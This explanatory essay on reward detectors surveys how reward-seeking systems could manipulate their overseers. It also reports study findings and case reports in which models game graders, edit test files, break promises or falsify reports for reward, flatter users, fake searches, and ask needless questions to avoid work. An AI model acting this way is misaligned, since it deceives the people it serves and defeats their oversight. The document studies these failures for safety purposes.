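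Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to change what users want, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They also point out that you can't tell from the numbers whether an influence is bad. If an assistant taught Bob to like vegetables instead of conspiracy theories, many people would approve. A detector that scores satisfaction therefore needs some way to tell education from manipulation other than the person's satisfaction afterwards.

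### Judging the future by present values

One remedy is to run the predicted results of each plan through the detector as it is now. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that the unhacked detector would then give a low score to a plan to hack it. This removes the incentive to tamper with the detector, but a system that relies on people's answers could still manipulate those people.

Dewey proposed a *value learner*, a system that has to find out what people value. It assigns a probability to each possible account of their values and updates these probabilities as evidence comes in. *Value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich and assigns equal probability to its customer wanting ham or cheese. If the drone judged every plan by its current probabilities, asking the customer would seem useless, because either sandwich would still seem to have a 50%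 chance of being right. It therefore has to judge plans by what it will have learned by the time it delivers the sandwich, and asking raises its chance of success to 100%.

*Value learners and wireheading* argues that the design rules out the usual way for the drone to give itself values that are easy to satisfy, because the update is an abstract calculation from the evidence and not a physical setting that the drone can change. The rules for what counts as evidence are also part of the design from the start. But a drone with only ham on board could still talk its customer into asking for ham. This would help the drone if those rules treat a coaxed answer as evidence of what the customer wants. Dewey's learner therefore still needs a detector that can recognise undue influence.

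A related danger is that a machine that already has some values may manipulate its learning of new ones to suit those it has. Armstrong (2015) studied this in *Motivated Value Selection* and found a full solution for agents that hold probabilities over possible values, such as Dewey's, but warned that this kind of design may be too restrictive.

Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*, the 2012 paper that replaced his original plan, used people's present values more directly. His design has two stages:

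1. A learning system builds a model of the world, including a model of every person, but takes no actions. Separate AIs of about human ability talk to people on its behalf.
2. An acting system uses that model to predict where each plan would lead. It lets the model of each person *as they are now* explore a short stretch of the predicted future and rate it from 0 to 1.

The score of a future is the average of f(rating) over everyone. The curve f rises more steeply at low ratings so that the machine puts more effort into helping the worst off.

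Suppose the robot's owner would rate life at 0.9 after losing all interest in friendship, but at only 0.7 after making friends, because friends can be difficult. A robot that maximised future ratings would persuade the owner to lose interest. Hibbard's machine would use the ratings the owner gives those two futures today. If those were 0.2 and 0.7, it would help the owner make friends. His design also uses a fixed list of people, so the machine has no reason to create new people who are easier to please.

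Hibbard admitted he couldn't prove that the design avoids all unintended behaviour. He also noted that the modelled person sees the future but doesn't live in it, and that human values don't meet the mathematical conditions for a consistent scoring rule. He argued that the machine would at least never cause human extinction, because nearly everyone would give that future the lowest possible rating. If the predictions are right, this argument is persuasive for an obvious disaster, but people exploring a short stretch of the future could easily miss a slow loss of something they valued.

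The design also makes the detector's task much bigger, because it has to predict how every person would judge futures unlike anything they have seen, which is an extreme distribution shift. The acting system searches for futures that get high ratings, so it could exploit errors in the detector's models of people just as a policy exploits errors in a reward model.

The main objection to following a person's present values is that they may be bad. The system then keeps serving those values, which Carroll and colleagues call "reward lock-in". If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he starts using the assistant, following his present values means showing him conspiracy theories forever. Carroll and colleagues also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user named Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then encourages those patterns even though he would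 have come to question them.

In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard asked whether we would want our world run according to the prejudices of past centuries, and concluded that the machine must periodically relearn people's values. Relearning helps only if people remain free to change their minds between updates. A machine that predicted the next update would have a reason to prevent those changes, because learning the new values would lead it to act in ways that score badly by its current ones.

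Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences should count over time and found flaws in all of them. Some led to unwanted influence, and others were so cautious that doing nothing was often the only acceptable choice. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that even an AI rewarded according to a person's true interests could change their preferences through its recommendations and gradually reduce their control over their future.

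### Approving actions in advance

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2014 that a machine should choose actions by predicted approval instead of by their results. An *approval-directed agent* estimates how highly an overseer would rate each possible action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest estimate. If the home robot considers brain surgery that would make its owner approve of everything, it uses the rating the owner would give the surgery before the operation.

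The overseer has to evaluate only the next action, not the whole future. Mistakes may also do less damage. A bored overseer who rates carelessly would probably get a machine that acts carelessly, not one that skillfully pursues the wrong goal. But the machine can't use a good idea unless the overseer can see that it is good. In chess, it would play the moves that the overseer thinks are best, even if it could find better ones. Christiano hoped to improve the overseer and the machine together, so that the overseer always stayed slightly ahead.

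The overseer can still be manipulated while rating. If the machine searches through long plans, it may find one whose description persuades the overseer to approve it. Rating one small action at a time makes this harder but doesn't rule out gradual influence. The robot's owner might approve each of 30 reassuring messages about living alone without ever approving a plan to end their interest in friendship.

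During training, if the robot acts before the approval arrives, it can earn a high score by altering the approval record. *Embedded Agency* describes a remedy called *decoupled* reinforcement learning, in which feedback about one situation comes from a different situation, so the robot can learn the right values even if some of the feedback is corrupt.

Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection, which Christiano reported on Arbital, a website that hosted articles about AI alignment. A system trained to predict approval might learn the rule that people approve of whatever maximises some quantity, but with the wrong quantity, and could then kill its users. Ordinary approvals could fit both this rule and the right one, so this is another case where the data doesn't determine which detector the system learns. Approval in advance removes the reward for changing people later, but it still needs a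 detector that correctly predicts considered approval of unfamiliar actions, including actions that would influence the overseer.

### Measuring whether a policy follows its grader

All these remedies assume that a policy might come to care about the source of its reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), a study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested whether language models already act this way. The paper uses *grader* for any automated process that scores a model's outputs, which includes a reward detector. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

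Normally the grader rewards what users want, so a model that serves the grader behaves just like one that serves users. The researchers needed to tell the two apart, but describing a conflict between the grader and users in the prompt wasn't reliable, because the model might not believe the prompt or might recognise a test. In one case, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

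Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and style guides, about an imaginary world. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and a second copy trained on documents with the preferences swapped. In one case, the styles were two equivalent ways to build a list in Python, a one-line "comprehension" and a longer loop. The documents described only what each party preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

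For comprehensions, the *grader gap* is

gap = rate(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − rate(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where each rate is the share of that copy's answers that use comprehensions. If the rates are 70% and 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero, and one that sided with users would have a negative gap.

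The two parties' preferences need to conflict. In early experiments, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models applied it to the other parties too. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and used comprehensions.

### What the study found

The researchers tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different points in a capabilities training run that included no safety training. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. The grader gap, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew during training against all three. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to authority in general. The growth was clear on short Python problems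 but mixed on some longer tasks.

Coding style is harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also set honesty against finishing the job. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then couldn't complete its task without it. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Gap |
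|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Anyone who saw only the 9% would think the late model was more honest. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

The researchers also measured two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit rewards. Both had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap was 33 points for the ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points for the version trained to exploit rewards. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood had already judged that gpt-oss-120b had learned to exploit rewards more strongly than Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned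 editing test files, so the larger gaps suggest that these models had learned something broader than that one exploit.

### How far to trust the measure

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing copy leaning slightly towards the grader.

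The researchers attribute this result to the model rather than the method. They say the original gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader, and the training to please users had worked least well. Their explanation is plausible because that training did move the gaps towards users. But it also means that a single positive gap is weak evidence about what a model mainly serves. Changes in the gap are stronger evidence, because a quirk in the documents, such as a more believable grader, would affect the early and late versions of o3 alike.

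The evidence of growth comes from one training run, which left out the safety training that released models normally receive. Most of the tasks were short. The extra training might have changed the models in unintended ways, and the researchers didn't compare them broadly with the originals. More capable models might also notice that someone had implanted a belief and hide their reaction to it.

The measure doesn't show why a model follows its grader either. The model might want approval for its own sake, or want to avoid modification so that it can pursue some other goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that other motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, and that people who look only for an interest in reward will miss them.

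### Passing a test of friendliness

A policy that models its grader can pass a test of friendliness without being friendly. Suppose a team thinks there is an 80% chance that its policy is friendly and a 20% chance that it does whatever it believes the grader rewards. A friendly policy passes the test 95% of the time, because it sometimes makes mistakes, and a grader-following policy passes 99% of the time. A pass should then slightly lower the team's confidence that the policy is friendly, from 80% to 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.198), or about 79%.

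A better detector wouldn't expose the grader-following policy, because the policy would follow that detector instead. Training away the policy's bad behaviour might only teach it which behaviour graders look for. Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing trained policies to check a repaired detector, but this has the same weakness if the policies can tell they are being compared.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps only when the model writes down its thoughts about the grader. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor that Anthropic used to read the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8. The monitor detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including ones where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

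A more informative test would change what the policy believes about its grader. One copy of the home robot could learn that its detector rewards keeping the owner company above all else while its designers want the owner to have friends, and another copy could learn the reverse. If the robot encouraged friendships only when it believed the detector rewarded this, its designers would know that its friendliness depended on the detector. If both copies encouraged friendships equally, that would be a good sign but not conclusive, because Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes fail to recall an implanted belief during a task, even if they can state it when asked directly.

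## Detector failures found in deployed systems

Faulty rewards also affect released products, and developers sometimes publish how they traced the fault. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI explained why its models had been comparing things to goblins for months.

### The goblins

ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", which came with standing instructions to be playful, wise and passionate about science. OpenAI also used a reward in training to encourage this style. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), that reward gave particularly high scores to metaphors about creatures. (The account doesn't say whether the scores came from a reward model or from a language model applying written criteria.)

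The first clear sign came in November 2025, when users complained that the newly released GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking the model for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked for those words to be included. Since the launch, "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT and "gremlin" 52% more common. Nobody found this especially alarming. OpenAI looked again after GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, mentioned goblins even more often.

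This time the investigators found that Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as any other response. This suggested that the goblins were linked to the personality, but it didn't show that the reward caused them. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which might have been enough to produce goblins, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

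To test the reward itself, the investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare the scores of answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. Suppose the model had answered a question about a slow database eight times. If the two answers that mentioned "a little goblin" averaged 7.5 and the other six averaged 7.1, the creature answers would have an advantage of 0.4 points. Comparing answers to the same task matters because some tasks tend to produce both goblins and high scores. A question about a fantasy game might do so even if the word had no effect on the reward.

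The Nerdy reward favoured the creature answers in 76.2% of the datasets the investigators checked. If the words were unrelated to the score, the figure would be about 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that could produce 76.2% is 21, with 16 in favour. Even then, if the datasets were independent, chance would produce 16 or more in favour about 1% of the time. The percentage doesn't measure how large the advantage was.

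This comparison is weaker than a controlled edit, which would change only the word and leave the rest of the answer alone. Answers that mentioned goblins may have been jokier overall, and the jokes may have earned the higher reward. This hardly affects the explanation of the habit, because training would still make mentions of goblins more common along with the jokes. It matters more for the repair, because a reward that gives higher scores to a certain kind of joke could favour some other word after the goblins are removed.

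The reward also may not have misjudged any single answer. OpenAI says one "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and a person rating playfulness might well have scored it highly too. The trouble came from repetition. A detector that scores one answer at a time can't account for jokes the user has already seen, so it could score every answer correctly and still produce a tiresome assistant.

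### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the model also mentioned goblins without them. OpenAI tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if mentions had tripled from 1 in 100 answers to 3 in 100 with the instructions, they might have risen from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000 without them. A policy is one network, so what it learns in one setting can affect its behaviour in others.

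Later training then gave the habit a second route. Developers often reuse a model's answers as examples for it or its successors to imitate. Some of those answers contained goblins, so the next model learned to produce goblins by imitation, with no reward needed. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 found many goblins and gremlins, and further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list of tics. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

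Fixing a faulty reward detector evidently doesn't fix the models and data it has already influenced. After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to a written instruction not to mention the creatures, which addresses the mentions but not their cause.

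Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year, which would put the first sightings well before GPT-5.1. OpenAI agrees that the habit may have started earlier. If it did, the Nerdy reward may have amplified a habit from another source. OpenAI's account also doesn't explain why the reward favored creatures in the first place. Training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward would show how much of the habit the reward caused, but OpenAI doesn't report such an experiment.

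### The GPT-4o update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released in April 2025 flattered people and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, many of whom used it for personal advice.

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published guidelines, and whether users like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

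A shift in weights can do this even if no individual reward changes. Suppose the main reward scores a correction of the restaurant owner's business plan 1 point above praise for it, and the thumbs reward scores the praise 2 points above the correction. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction wins by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the praise wins by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A team that tested each reward separately would get the same results before and after the change. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published its weights.)

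The evidence about the cause is weaker here than in the goblin case. OpenAI calls its explanation an "early assessment" and says several changes may have contributed, including fresher data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. It doesn't report comparing the thumbs reward's scores for flattering and candid answers, or retraining the model without that reward. The explanation fits what researchers have found about raters who share a user's mistakes, but nobody outside the company can tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs reward.

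### Tests that passed

The update went through four kinds of check before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Fixed sets of test questions, including some on behaviour | Generally good |
| Safety tests, mostly about malicious users | Didn't track sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some said the model "felt" slightly off |

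The user trial was a poor check on whether users' ratings were worth training on, although it looks like the strongest evidence in the table because it involved real people with real questions. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to earn, so the trial could show that training had worked. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the reward and the test shared a method, so their agreement was weak evidence of validity.

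The expert testers, who used a different method, came closest to finding the problem. But they didn't identify it as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on several sets of favourable numbers over a few testers' impressions, which it later called "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

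OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It can now block a launch if testers think the model behaves badly, even when the user trial looks good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let volunteers try some updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. Most of these changes affect the tests and who can overrule them, so they would help OpenAI catch a bad reward but wouldn't improve the next one.

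OpenAI also proposed changing the reward in its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. It attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and said future training would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is perhaps a better target than momentary approval, but people can stay satisfied with flattery for a long time.

### A coding assistant that avoided its work

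Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its Composer model on users' reactions and can release a new version every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two faults in Composer's reward.

The first failure involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. The engineers had been discarding any example that contained an invalid command. Training therefore discouraged failed attempts at hard tasks but not invalid commands, and Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid commands as bad outcomes.

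In the second case, part of the reward came from the edits Composer made to a user's code. Composer could lower its score by making a bad edit but not by making no edit, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Some clarifying questions are useful, so a few more wouldn't have looked like a fault, but the reward favored asking no matter how often Composer did it. The engineers noticed the problem because they were monitoring how often Composer edited code, and they changed the reward.

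The first fault came from which examples reached training, and the second from how the reward treated doing nothing. Both could have occurred even with a detector that accurately identified good code.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real users supply the reward, because people trying to get work done will object. They write that if the reward "truly captures what users want", a higher score means a better model. That is true, but the condition is hard to meet. Users are less likely to object to a hidden bug than to a command that visibly fails, and in the GPT-4o trial they seemed to like what was wrong with the model. Cursor measures success partly by how rarely users send a dissatisfied reply, and that measure would also improve if mistakes became harder to notice.

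### Sums disguised as searches

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as a form of reward hacking. The underlying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, doesn't identify the reward responsible, which is the most important part of a case report.

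Replaying real conversations is a good way to catch misbehaviour early. Researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove its last reply, and have the new model write one instead. An automated audit then searches the new replies for misbehaviour. This audit would have found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release. Models also have trouble recognising the replay as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, about the same as for real ones (5.4%), compared with at least 98.9% for each group of conventional tests. This makes it harder for a model to behave well only when it detects a test.

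Calculator hacking continued after it was discovered. It occurred in 11.0 of every 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 and 35.2 with GPT-5.4, even though OpenAI was checking for it before release, according to the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). The replay had predicted only 1.7 for GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the replay and the real product, which they expect to reduce.

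The same study measured needless requests for confirmation, which resemble Composer's clarifying questions. The requests fell from 45.0 per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 to 17.6 with GPT-5.4. A similar reward might have caused both companies' problem, since a model that asks a question can't yet have failed the task, but the study doesn't identify the cause.

### Who noticed, and how soon

OpenAI acted on the GPT-4o update three days after the rollout began. The goblin mentions lasted about four months from the first word count to the end of the Nerdy personality, and longer if the early sightings count. One reason for the difference is that GPT-4o's sycophancy did more harm. The update also changed the model's manner almost overnight, so users could compare it with the version they had used that week, whereas goblin mentions increased over several releases. The three days cover only the sudden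 increase in sycophancy. A milder form could have been present for much longer, since OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

In both cases, people noticed something odd before they had any useful measurement of it. Testers felt that something was off, and a researcher kept seeing goblins in the model's output. Composer's clarifying questions are the exception because the engineers already had a chart of the editing rate, but such a chart helps only if someone has thought to track the relevant quantity.

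Automated searches have a similar limit. Williams and colleagues audited real GPT-5.4 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026 and found no new type of misbehaviour, although Gizmodo reports that around the time of that model's release some users complained about goblins in "almost every conversation". The audit was looking for misalignment, which presumably doesn't include mentioning goblins. Automated searches can also miss rare faults. OpenAI says its replay method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A service that handled a billion messages a day could have up to 5,000 such failures daily that go unmeasured.

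### Faults that nobody reports

Unneeded mentions of goblins are about as easy to find as a fault can be. Users notice them, a program can count them, and hardly any answer about databases needs one. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident answers would be harder to detect, because there would be no single word to search for and each answer would look normal. Investigators could still compare overconfident and modest answers to the same task, but they would first have to suspect the problem and find a reliable way to label the answers.

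Published cases can't show how often rewards go wrong, because developers may have caught many other faults before release without reporting them, and some may still be operating unnoticed. Most reports of bad behaviour also don't identify a cause. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports deception in 1.6% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's real traffic, counting invented facts, false claims about tools and reward hacking, but doesn't trace any of it to a particular reward.

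Outsiders also can't repeat the goblin comparison or check how much the thumbs data mattered, because only the developers have the rewards, the training answers and the test results. What outsiders learn can depend on a company's willingness to elaborate. OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o case, which the software developer Simon Willison called "relatively thin", didn't disclose that some testers had raised doubts before the launch. OpenAI disclosed this in a second account later the same week, which Willison (2025) compared to a good report on a service outage.
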